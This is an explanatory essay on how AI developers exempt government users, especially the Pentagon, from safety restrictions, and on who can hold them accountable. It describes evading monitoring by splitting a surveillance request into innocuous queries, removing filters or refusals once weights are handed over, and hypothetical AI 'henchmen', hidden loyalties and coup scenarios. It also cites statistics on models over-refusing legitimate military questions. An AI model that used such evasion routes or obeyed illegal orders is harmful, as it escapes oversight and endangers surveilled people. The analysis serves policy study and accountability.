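# Accountability when AI developers exempt government users from safety restrictions

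## How governments come to receive AI with fewer restrictions

Companies that develop large AI models restrict how the public can use them. The models refuse some requests, software around them blocks others, and published rules forbid certain categories of use. Some governments get models from the same companies on looser terms. The best-documented of these customers is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. It has bought from four American developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and has pressed them to give up limits they set themselves.

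Safeguards are everything a developer does to stop harmful use of a model. An exemption is any arrangement that gives a government customer weaker safeguards than the public gets. Exemptions can be justified, since intelligence analysts have to read about bombs and soldiers have to ask about weapons. But each one removes a check on how the government uses the model, so somebody else has to watch for abuse, with enough information to notice it and enough power to act on it.

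### The safeguards on a commercial model

Suppose an analyst at a government agency uploads two years of a named journalist's travel bookings, phone contacts and social-media posts. The analyst then asks a model for a profile covering where the journalist goes, whom they meet and what they think of the government. Commercial safeguards exist to catch requests like this. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains how the company layers these safeguards around its Claude models.

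Anthropic applies the first restriction, refusal training, while it trains a model. Its staff decide what kinds of help the model should learn to decline and adjust the training accordingly. The resulting tendency to decline is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so it remains wherever the model is deployed. A model trained this way may decline to help with the journalist's file.

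Filters check what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic's filters are several classifiers that run at once during the conversation, each a Claude model set to detect one kind of violation. When a classifier detects one, the system can give the main model extra instructions to steer its answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. These filters and the monitoring described below make up the safety stack, the systems that run around a model while it is in use.

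The developer's published usage policy lists what customers may not do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from compiling dossiers on individuals to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them, and from tracking people's movements, communications or associations without their consent. The profile of the journalist breaks both rules. Breaking a rule gives the company grounds to warn the customer or to slow, suspend or end the service, but a written rule does not block any use by itself.

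Account monitoring makes that threat real. A careful analyst could split the profile into forty ordinary questions, such as one about a hotel booking and another about a phone number, and each might pass the filters. To catch this, Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and examines the summaries for patterns that appear only across a whole account. This method works only if the company can see the traffic.

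### Five forms of exemption

An exemption can apply to any of these layers. Private customers can also get some latitude. Anthropic, for example, lets security researchers and life scientists apply for adjusted safeguards. Government exemptions go further and can allow uses, such as surveillance, that the public rules ban outright. They range from light to heavy depending on how much the developer can still monitor and stop.

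The lightest form is **permission for a banned use**, which changes the rules but not the model. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes one such exception, which lets selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking or identify covert influence campaigns. This exception may permit the profile if the journalist is a foreigner abroad and the agency has legal authority to gather intelligence on them, but not if the journalist is a citizen at home. In both cases the model may still decline, because its training has not changed.

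**Relaxed filters.** The developer changes the safety filters around the model for the customer. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Google agreed in April 2026 to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, complained that the company "commits to modify safety filters at government request" (Fortune, 2026). With the relevant classifier switched off, the analyst's request reaches the model without any steering, the answer comes back unchecked, and only the model's training can lead it to refuse. A developer that sets its own filters can weigh each change, but one that has promised to change them on request has given that judgement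 to the customer, even if its own engineers still do the work.

A developer can also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. Anthropic offers US national security agencies models called Claude Gov, which "refuse less when engaging with classified information". The company says that these models went through the same safety testing as its others and that only people who work in classified environments can use them. If the journalist's file carried secret markings, a public model might refuse the task because of the markings alone, and Claude Gov would be more likely to do it. But Anthropic describes only how the models handle classified material and doesn't mention surveillance. Testing would be needed to find out whether such a model is also more likely to profile a journalist.

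The demand for these variants rests on refusal rates, the share of requests that a model declines, but published rates vary widely. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) found rates as high as 98.2% on military questions that its authors consider legitimate. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a separate test of military judgement, the model that refused most often declined nine questions, or 1.7% of the total. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on what the testers ask, so neither number represents military use in general. Even rare refusals can still matter, because those in *ARMOR 2025* tended to fall on high-stakes questions, such as when soldiers may open fire or how they must treat detainees.

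A government edition of an AI product is not necessarily exempt from the public version's safety restrictions. In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil to GenAI.mil, its in-house AI portal for more than three million potential users. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes a tool for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A secure version of an office assistant may well decline the request for the journalist's profile, just as the public version would.

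The **"all lawful uses"** contract standard lets the customer do anything the law allows, whatever the developer's usage policy says. The Pentagon argues that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes" without constraint, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In February 2026, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* reported that xAI had accepted the standard for classified systems. Google followed in April with a contract that gives it no veto over how the government uses its models, according to an anonymous source's account summarised in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. The full text of the contract is secret.

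This is a large change for the journalist, because the developer's ban on dossiers no longer applies and whether the agency may profile this person depends only on the law. The agency's own lawyers will normally be the first to judge that, and perhaps the only ones. The term does not in itself alter the software, so the model may still decline to write a profile that the analyst has a contractual right to request. A customer with this term therefore has a reason to ask for relaxed filters as well.

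In the most extensive arrangement, the developer hands over the model's weights to run on the customer's machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that it was running OpenAI's o3 model on its Venado supercomputer, which sits on a classified network (a government network for secret material, cut off from the public internet and usually from the developer). Keating (2026) reports in the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative brought the weights there in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reproduces the passage.

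A customer in this position can run the journalist's profile without any of the traffic reaching the developer. With full access to the weights, it could also remove the filters or retrain the model until it stopped refusing. A contract can forbid all this, but the developer would have to rely on the customer to report a breach. OpenAI did keep some involvement at Los Alamos. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, it promises a selective review of use cases and advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. The usefulness of such a review depends on what the laboratory shows the reviewers.

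In practice, deals combine these forms, and a developer may accept one that seems like a major change but refuse another. Anthropic built a model variant that refuses less, but it rejected an "all lawful uses" term because it wanted contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The label "government model" therefore means little without details of which layers have changed.

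### What accountability means

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a situation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question the actor and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the common use of the word for anything that sounds like good government, and one can check it against facts. Bovens deliberately includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is merely providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose them.

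Bovens distinguishes accountability from both transparency and control. Transparency is not enough for accountability, because publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it. The public can learn from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov that the models exist, but nobody can use the announcement to question an agency about what it did with them. Control is broader than accountability because it includes preventing actions in advance. A filter that blocks the journalist's profile does this, and no one has to explain anything when it works. Without the filter, the agency can act first, so oversight depends more on explanation afterwards.

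Several forums could demand that explanation.

- The developer can question its customer and cut off the service, as far as the contract allows. It is an awkward judge, since it earns money from the customer and granted the exemption itself.
- An inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within government, can examine files that outsiders never see. Bovens observes that ombudsmen and audit offices can usually expose failings but not enforce a remedy, and an inspector general often depends on others in the same way.
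- A court judges by the most precise standards and can make binding orders. Somebody has to bring the case, however, and the journalist probably has no idea that the profile exists.
- A legislature can summon ministers, change the law and withhold money.
- The public, largely through the press, can punish a government at elections or damage a company's name. Bovens doubts that public scrutiny always amounts to full accountability, because the power to judge and sanction is often missing.

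Each forum applies its own test, so a profile that satisfies a court may still breach a contract or appal a parliament. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. A forum may also struggle to find out who did what, which is the problem of many hands. An analyst asked for the journalist's profile, a supervisor assigned the work, a lawyer cleared it and the developer relaxed the filter, and each can blame another. The agency must account for what it did with the model, and the developer must account separately for supplying it on those terms.

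### Four instruments of oversight

Forums need means to do this work, and four recur in laws, contracts and proposals.

A usage log records who asked a system for what, when, and what it returned. Who holds the log matters as much as what is in it. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises businesses that build on Claude to store an identifier with each request and to consider assigning one to each user, but lets them decide whether to share the identifiers with Anthropic. An agency that followed this advice without sharing them could trace the journalist's profile to one analyst, while Anthropic would see only an account.

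An audit right is a legal or contractual power to inspect usage logs and question the users. Anthropic's terms for sales to US agencies through the reseller Carahsoft contain a weaker provision. It requires the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how it uses the service, but does not let Anthropic inspect the logs itself.

A scope limit is a written restriction on what a system may be used for, who may use it, with what data, and where. For example, a model might be restricted to foreign intelligence. The limit gives auditors a standard for judging what an agency did. An auditor who finds a journalist's profile in the log can check it against the limit. If the terms allow "all lawful uses", the auditor can check it only against the general law, which may be unclear on the point.

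In legislative review, a parliament or its committees examine whether the arrangement should exist and on what terms, through notices, reports, hearings or approval of funds. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would make the US defence secretary set new reporting requirements for commercial AI models in use at the Pentagon.

The instruments depend on one another. An oversight body can't use a log that no one is allowed to inspect, and if a system keeps no log, auditors have to rely on what people remember.

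### Chronology

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Axios reported that in February 2026 xAI accepted "all lawful uses" for classified systems and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers security, which bars the supplier from defence work. In April 2026 Google signed its own agreement for classified use on the "all lawful" standard. In late August 2026 a federal district judge ruled against the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, calling it "illegal and baseless" (quoted in Vincent, 2026). On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), by which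 time the Pentagon had moved roughly 90% of its classified work to other suppliers' models. In October 2026 senators proposed the reporting bill, and 17 former officials urged the appeals court to reconsider (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

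## Arguments over who should set and police the limits

One body could set limits on a government's use of AI and another could check that the government keeps to them. The main candidates for these roles are the elected government, the supplier, independent assessors and the legislature, and each has found advocates since the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began.

### Four candidates

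Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argues for the government that limits should come from the democratic process, in which Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write regulations to carry them out. In his view, a company that adds its own restrictions is making policy that nobody voted for, which he called "not democratic", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He does want guardrails, as long as they are "tuned for military applications".

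Michael also has practical reasons. According to his account in The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump's War Department*, Anthropic offered exceptions for particular scenarios, such as a drone swarm or a hypersonic missile, but he replied that he could not predict every military use of AI for the next twenty years. Fortune (2026) quotes his fear that "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the middle of a fight and left troops at risk. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no company would dictate the terms of operational decisions or object to individual uses.

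Rozenshtein (2026), who distrusts the current administration, makes the best argument for this position in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*. Rozenshtein asks readers to imagine a different president in 2029 and a supplier, say xAI, that refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Anyone who wants Anthropic to have a veto has to consider giving one to every other supplier too.

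But the Pentagon's position depends heavily on who decides what is lawful. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that under an "any lawful use" term the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment", while a contractor's remedy may come months or years later. According to CBS News, the Pentagon says federal law already prevents mass surveillance of Americans and internal military policies already restrict fully autonomous weapons. The department can rewrite an internal policy without asking Congress, so Michael's democratic argument is much weaker for weapons than for surveillance. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," Michael told CBS. That may be true, but it does not explain how the military would be held to account.

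Anthropic's case starts from a gap in the law. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) notes that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Few agencies had the staff to turn millions of these records into profiles, but a model can do it automatically. An agency could therefore buy the journalist's location history and have a model build the rest of the profile, possibly without breaking any law. Amodei also makes an exception for fully autonomous weapons, mainly because he thinks current models are too unreliable and would put soldiers and civilians at risk, though he thinks democracies may eventually need such weapons.

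In a second statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei says that operational decisions belong to the military and that his exceptions concern only broad areas of use. He claims that a private company is free to refuse to sell for some purposes and that the customer is free to go elsewhere, and Rozenshtein agrees with that much.

The limits a supplier sets have only a modest effect. Rozenshtein predicted in February 2026 that if Anthropic held firm, the government would get unconstrained AI from another supplier, and Anthropic's main rivals soon made agreements for classified use. A supplier's limits also last only as long as its management wants them. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits Anthropic with resisting more forcefully than any other major AI company, but objects that the use of AI to pick bombing targets should not depend on "the moral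 fortitude of a single CEO".

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, does not trust AI companies to judge the risks of their own products. She criticized Pentagon contracts under which the companies were to forecast those risks. She told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes", and that independent assessment would serve the public better. Her objection also applies to Anthropic's red lines. Amodei told CBS that "we are a good judge of what our models can do reliably", but Khlaaf's point is that nobody should have to take a seller's word for that, whether the seller is urging caution or offering reassurance.

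The Pentagon may not be able to do the judging either. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon has the data to monitor proprietary systems, and say that it has sharply cut its own efforts to test major weapons and assess civilian harm. Independent assessors could fill some of that gap, for example by measuring how often a model picks out the wrong person as a target. They could not settle whether a government ought to profile its own citizens, so Khlaaf's proposal is more useful for checking systems than for deciding what limits to set.

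Rozenshtein argues that only legislation survives a change of supplier or president. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy, say what companies must or must not build into them, and require public reports on their use. Toh and Ayoub find gaps and loopholes in the existing rules and argue for regulation and oversight from acquisition to deployment.

Both sides of the Anthropic dispute say they would accept limits set by Congress. "If Congress wants to act, great," Michael said, and Amodei, in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, called the question Congress's job in the long run. They disagree about what should happen until Congress acts. Michael thinks the military should be free to use the technology in any way Congress has not forbidden, while Amodei thinks a supplier should refuse the few uses where it believes the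 law has fallen behind. Congress could take a long time to act. By 27 February, when the dispute came to a head, lawmakers had done little beyond a letter from four senators urging more negotiation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

### The comparison with an arms maker

The Pentagon thinks the military should decide how to use AI, as it does with any other technology or weapon it buys (Semafor's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*). Rozenshtein illustrates this view by saying that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell the Pentagon which missions it could fly.

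When the CBS interviewer raised a similar comparison with Boeing, Amodei answered that AI is new and moving fast, whereas a general has a pretty good idea of how an aircraft works. This reply is not very strong because, as the interviewer pointed out, if AI keeps moving at this pace the government may never catch up, and the supplier's temporary role would become permanent. Amodei said that the law needs to catch up "only once" because so few uses are a problem. That may be true, but his list had two items in February 2026 and could grow.

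A better reply is that a supplier hosting a model handles every request, whereas the maker of a fighter jet may supply parts and software for decades but does not take part in each flight. Tillipman describes OpenAI's account of its Pentagon arrangement, in which the model runs only in the cloud, cleared OpenAI staff stay involved, and the company can update its classifiers and check for itself whether anyone has crossed its red lines. If an analyst used such a service to profile the journalist, the supplier could be processing the request on its own systems, with some ability to notice it. Lockheed Martin is never in that position, so its example offers little guidance on what a host should do about requests it notices.

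However, hosting also strengthens the Pentagon's complaint, because a company that can block requests could do so during a battle. Michael has asked what would stop a supplier with red lines from shutting the service down over a disagreement. The supplier has more power than an arms maker normally has, but that power may be limited. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude running until it had a replacement.

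The comparison with arms makers works much better once the developer hands over the weights, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos, because the customer then has something close to a delivered aircraft. Even then, the developer, like an arms maker, has already decided what the product can do. A manufacturer can decline to build a certain weapon without claiming command of the army. A developer can likewise train its model to refuse certain tasks and let the buyer decide whether to accept it. So although the comparison is a good argument against suppliers approving individual missions, it gives little reason to stop them from limiting what they sell.

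### Police patrols and fire alarms

Whoever sets the limits, someone has to find out when a government breaks them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, describes two ways a legislature can do this. In "police patrol" oversight, the legislature inspects a sample of an agency's work through hearings, audits and studies, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens, interest groups and the press spot violations and raise them with the agency, the courts or the legislature itself, and then it responds to their complaints.

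McCubbins and Schwartz thought that legislators had good reason to prefer "fire alarms", which rely on outsiders to report problems, to "police patrols", in which legislators inspect a sample of an agency's conduct themselves. Patrols take up time on conduct that harms nobody and miss problems outside the sample. Alarms direct legislators to cases that people care about, and the people who raise them do much of the work. On this view, a Congress that carries out few routine inspections may still be overseeing an agency quite well.

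The argument depends on somebody being able to notice a problem. The journalist probably doesn't know about the profile, and so can't complain about it. Interest groups and reporters have the same trouble. Toh and Ayoub write that basic facts about which systems the Pentagon is adopting, how safe they are, and whether their use follows the laws of war are often hidden from both Congress and the public. The military's inventories of its AI are secret. A year without complaints could therefore mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody outside could tell.

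A hosting supplier could in principle report problems, since it sees the traffic, but it would be reporting its own customer, and on a classified network it usually sees nothing. Oversight of secret uses therefore has to rely mostly on security-cleared inspectors who read usage logs on a schedule. This costs more than waiting for complaints, and the inspectors have to know which systems exist before they can pick a sample.

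### Refusal as a check on illegal orders

Even when an order is secret, the officials who carry it out know about it and can refuse or report it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that this is a significant safeguard against tyranny. An elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need soldiers, police and civil servants to go along, and some of them might refuse out of conscience or fear of prosecution.

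An AI system may have neither concern. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to whoever directs them and obey the law only to keep that person out of trouble. In their example, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by faking a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden but not an AI agent that did the same thing while running the prison, because the relevant statute covers only persons. The medical staff were deceived and the state is immune in this example, so the prisoner would have no one to sue if an AI agent were responsible.

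That case involves an AI acting as an official, but an AI used as a tool can weaken the same check. Compiling the journalist's profile by hand might take several analysts, any of whom could object or go to an inspector general. With a model that never refuses, one willing analyst may be enough. Salon (2026) describes a related shift in the military debate, from keeping a human "in the loop" for each decision to having one "on the loop" as a supervisor who can step in. Amodei raises an extreme version of the worry when he asks "who can say no" if one person coordinates an army of ten million drones.

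*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could deploy systems that are loyal only to them, somebody could build a hidden loyalty into a system, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. An exemption that removes refusals would make the first easier if a model that had previously refused to help with illegal orders would now help with them.

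There are signs that government models already treat this kind of refusal differently. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, likens Claude's refusal to help concentrate power illegitimately to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the Pentagon. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* quotes a description of the government model as "less prone to refuse requests that would be prohibited in the civilian context". This is broader than tolerance for secret markings, but it doesn't show that the model would help with an illegal order.

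As a remedy, O'Keefe and colleagues propose requiring AI agents in high-stakes government work to refuse illegal actions. This should in theory suit the Pentagon, since a model that refuses only illegal requests never blocks a lawful one. But the model has to judge legality on the spot and will sometimes be wrong, which brings back Michael's fear of a refusal in mid-battle. A supplier can also limit the government without writing the limit into any contract, by training the model to read surveillance law strictly.

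Some critics doubt that existing law is adequate. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may not cover actions that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and that concepts such as intent are hard to apply to machines. The purchased-data profile is an example of the first problem, because a law-following model will write it if no law forbids it.

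Human officials may also be a weak check, since many have obeyed illegal orders and armies do not generally encourage soldiers to question them. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, grants that individuals are sometimes wicked but replies that any one of them can do only limited damage, whereas a single AI system could eventually do the work of whole bureaucracies. The stakes are highest with nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control with helping to avoid nuclear war and asks whether military AI can allow the same kind of disobedience. It suggests that if a system is too dangerous to be allowed to disobey, perhaps nobody should build it.

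O'Keefe now accepts that law-following AI is not enough, because the law will always have gaps and clever systems will be good at finding them. He proposes that Congress approve the riskiest deployments one at a time. Congress would ban AI by default in fields such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence, with some exceptions for narrow systems and testing. To use a system in one of these fields, the president would have to submit its design, test results, safeguards, and permitted users and purposes. Congress would then have to pass an ordinary law allowing it, perhaps with an expiry date.

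This would put a scope limit and a legislative review in place before anyone switched the system on. It would also give much technical work to a legislature that struggles to pass ordinary bills. O'Keefe proposes an expert office inside Congress to help, but concedes that extra resources are unlikely to wake Congress "from its current slumber".

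## Developers' usage policies and their exceptions for governments

Developers currently hold the approval power that O'Keefe would give to Congress, and they exercise it under usage policies that they write and can change. Readers can learn little from these policies about what happens inside an agency. But the policies are public and most carry dates, so anyone can compare versions to see which bans a company has kept, reworded or dropped, and how much room it has left itself for exceptions.

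### Anthropic's government clause

Anthropic's current policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, keeps the clause that lets the company tailor its restrictions for "certain governmental customers". The remaining protections must be adequate "in Anthropic's judgment", so the company alone decides whether they are. The clause does not oblige Anthropic to publish an exception, name the customer, tell a regulator or set an end date. It also does not list any restriction that a contract can never loosen.

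The June 2024 version of the policy contained the same clause, word for word, but the bans around it have since become longer. In 2024 Anthropic forbade customers to track a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent. The policy now also lists movements, online activities and associations, and extends to "analysis of previously collected data". That wording fits the journalist's profile almost exactly, even if the agency bought all the records. The weapons rule now covers software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications, which draw on misuse the company had seen in areas such as surveillance and weapons development. Private customers therefore face more explicit limits than they did in 2024, but government customers may not, because Anthropic can waive the new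 wording as easily as the old.

In 2024, Anthropic made an exception to its usage policy for foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples included analysis of trafficking and covert influence, and warnings of possible military action, which could give diplomats time to prevent it. The rest of the policy still applied, including the bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exception covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's scale of safety requirements, which become stricter as models become more capable.

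This is a fairly precise scope limit. An auditor with the usage logs could check whether each request concerned foreign intelligence and went to a permitted model. But Anthropic did not name the agencies or publish the contract wording in its announcement, and its summary does not settle hard cases. For example, if the journalist is a citizen who talks regularly to a foreign official, an analyst could describe a profile of either person as foreign intelligence.

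The range of uses had apparently widened by June 2025, when Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models and suggested them for strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment. Some of these uses may need no exception, since the general policy doesn't ban planning. Operational support might need one, because it could include battlefield management, which the policy bans. Anthropic did not say in the announcement which bans still applied to Claude Gov customers or whether the models were within the 2024 safety level.

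Anthropic said the models were better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, at languages and dialects important to national security, and at interpreting cybersecurity data. Of the improvements it described, only the handling of classified material involved refusing less. Anthropic did not reveal how the models' safety test results compared with those of its other models.

Anthropic was stricter with the police. In 2024 it banned "any official local, state or national law enforcement application", apart from back-office work and some analysis to find missing persons. Anthropic said in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that it had reworded these rules without changing what they allowed. However, the current policy instead bans particular uses, such as suggesting whom to investigate or arrest, along with any law enforcement application that impairs people's civil liberties. A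 new kind of police use is therefore permitted unless one of these bans covers it, where previously Anthropic would have had to list it as an exception.

The rules did have some effect on customers. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, citing Semafor, describes law enforcement agencies that felt stifled by the rules and an administration annoyed that Anthropic refused to allow surveillance. If agencies could have ignored the ban, they would have had little reason to complain about it.

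The number of agencies with looser terms is not public. About 500 federal, state and local government organisations in the United States use Claude, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). Those without a tailored contract must follow the ordinary policy, which requires, for example, that a qualified person review an AI recommendation to refuse someone asylum or public benefits.

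### OpenAI's move from a ban to case-by-case approval

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". It then deleted the phrase without announcing it, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The new policy kept a broader rule against harming people and gave developing or using weapons as an example. A spokesperson first said that OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. In a later email, he added that the company hoped to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

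Khlaaf, who then worked at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the old policy had clearly disallowed military work, while the new one emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought that a ban on weapons alone could leave OpenAI free to support military operations in other ways. The company's later work for the Pentagon supports her reading.

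The most important change to OpenAI's rules on military use does not appear in the company's changelog. The full entry for that day reads, "We've updated our Usage Policies to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance." Outsiders who want to monitor these policies therefore have to save old versions and compare the texts themselves.

OpenAI later required customers to get its approval for sensitive government work. A copy of its 2025 policy bans use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". The version in force since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), adds law enforcement. When OpenAI considers an exception, it reviews the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. An approval covers only that partner, use and set of conditions. This is more structured than Anthropic's clause, although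 OpenAI says only that these uses "may require written terms" and doesn't specify which restrictions it might lift. For instance, the policy says customers may "never" use its services for real-time biometric identification in public spaces, but it is unclear whether an approved agency could.

A separate OpenAI document, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (July 2026), sets minimum standards for work with national security and law enforcement customers. OpenAI says it wrote these principles with help from David Kris, an outside national security expert, and that they cover its existing work with the Pentagon. Under them, OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, and uses that evade the law or oversight.

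OpenAI's surveillance ban covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic collection, analysis or monitoring, and retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights. An agency that profiled the journalist to punish critical reporting would clearly break the rule. If the agency gave another reason, had some legal authority and accepted some limits, it could argue that the profile was authorised and constrained. So the principles may not close the gap Amodei identified in the law on purchased data.

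The rule on force is similarly flexible. OpenAI will not support systems that choose and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization", but a person does not have to approve each action if people have made informed decisions about matters such as the type of target, the area and the duration. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", though OpenAI promises to scrutinise it more closely. The public, by contrast, may not use OpenAI's models to develop, buy or use weapons at all. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing both sets of rules.

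OpenAI is unusually direct about not wanting to police its government customers. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) argues that overseeing the government is a job for elected officials and public institutions. OpenAI's principles therefore call for government oversight officials to be able to examine high-risk deployments. Where the risk warrants it, OpenAI would add audit logs, classifiers that detect misuse, or AI tools for the overseers. It also says it should not deploy powerful systems where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use". This condition would be strong if an outsider could enforce it, but OpenAI currently decides whether the oversight is good enough and whether the risk calls for logs.

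OpenAI expects its decisions to form a body of "case law". But in the principles, it promises to share these precedents only "with the company", as far as law and security allow. Courts publish most of their reasoning, so outsiders can notice when a court treats similar cases differently. A legislator would have no way to check OpenAI's precedents for such inconsistencies.

OpenAI is also offering oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It plans to test tools that would let reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and other records behind a government decision made with AI. OpenAI says the reviewers' institutions would keep control of the evidence and findings. Small oversight offices could probably use the help, but accepting it is somewhat awkward because they may have to investigate OpenAI's products. That gives them a good reason to insist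 on tools that work with any company's models, which OpenAI promises "where feasible".

### Google and Meta

According to Data Center Dynamics, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listed AI applications in 2018 that the company promised not to pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that when a news agency asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention the old promises.

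In their place, Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. A letter to Google published by Senator Markey's office criticised the new language as vague. The new language is also harder to check. Under the old pledge, a journalist who discovered that Google was building a weapon had found a violation. Now the journalist would also have to learn what oversight Google had arranged and show that it was not "appropriate".

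Google's separate policy for users of its generative AI, the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". When Google introduced exceptions, it cited educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses. The exceptions clause doesn't mention governments, but a defence ministry could easily argue that its work has substantial public benefits.

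Meta gave US defence users permission to use its Llama models in November 2024, even though Llama's standard terms barred military use. But because anyone can download Llama's weights, Meta had little power to prevent such use before and has little ability to monitor it now.

The table compares the three companies that sell access mainly to models they control.

| Developer | Who decides on an exemption | Is it public? | What stays banned | Who checks |
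|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic, by contract | The clause is, and so is a summary of the 2024 exceptions; the clause does not require publication of the contracts | No fixed minimum in the clause; the 2024 exceptions kept the bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations | Anthropic's Safeguards Team |
| OpenAI | OpenAI, case by case | The approval rule and principles are; precedents stay inside the company | Mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, and evasion of the law or oversight | OpenAI reviews proposed uses; it expects government bodies to oversee high-risk deployments |
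| Google | Google | The general clause is; the Pentagon contract is secret | No fixed minimum in the clause | For its products in general, automated systems and human reviewers at Google |

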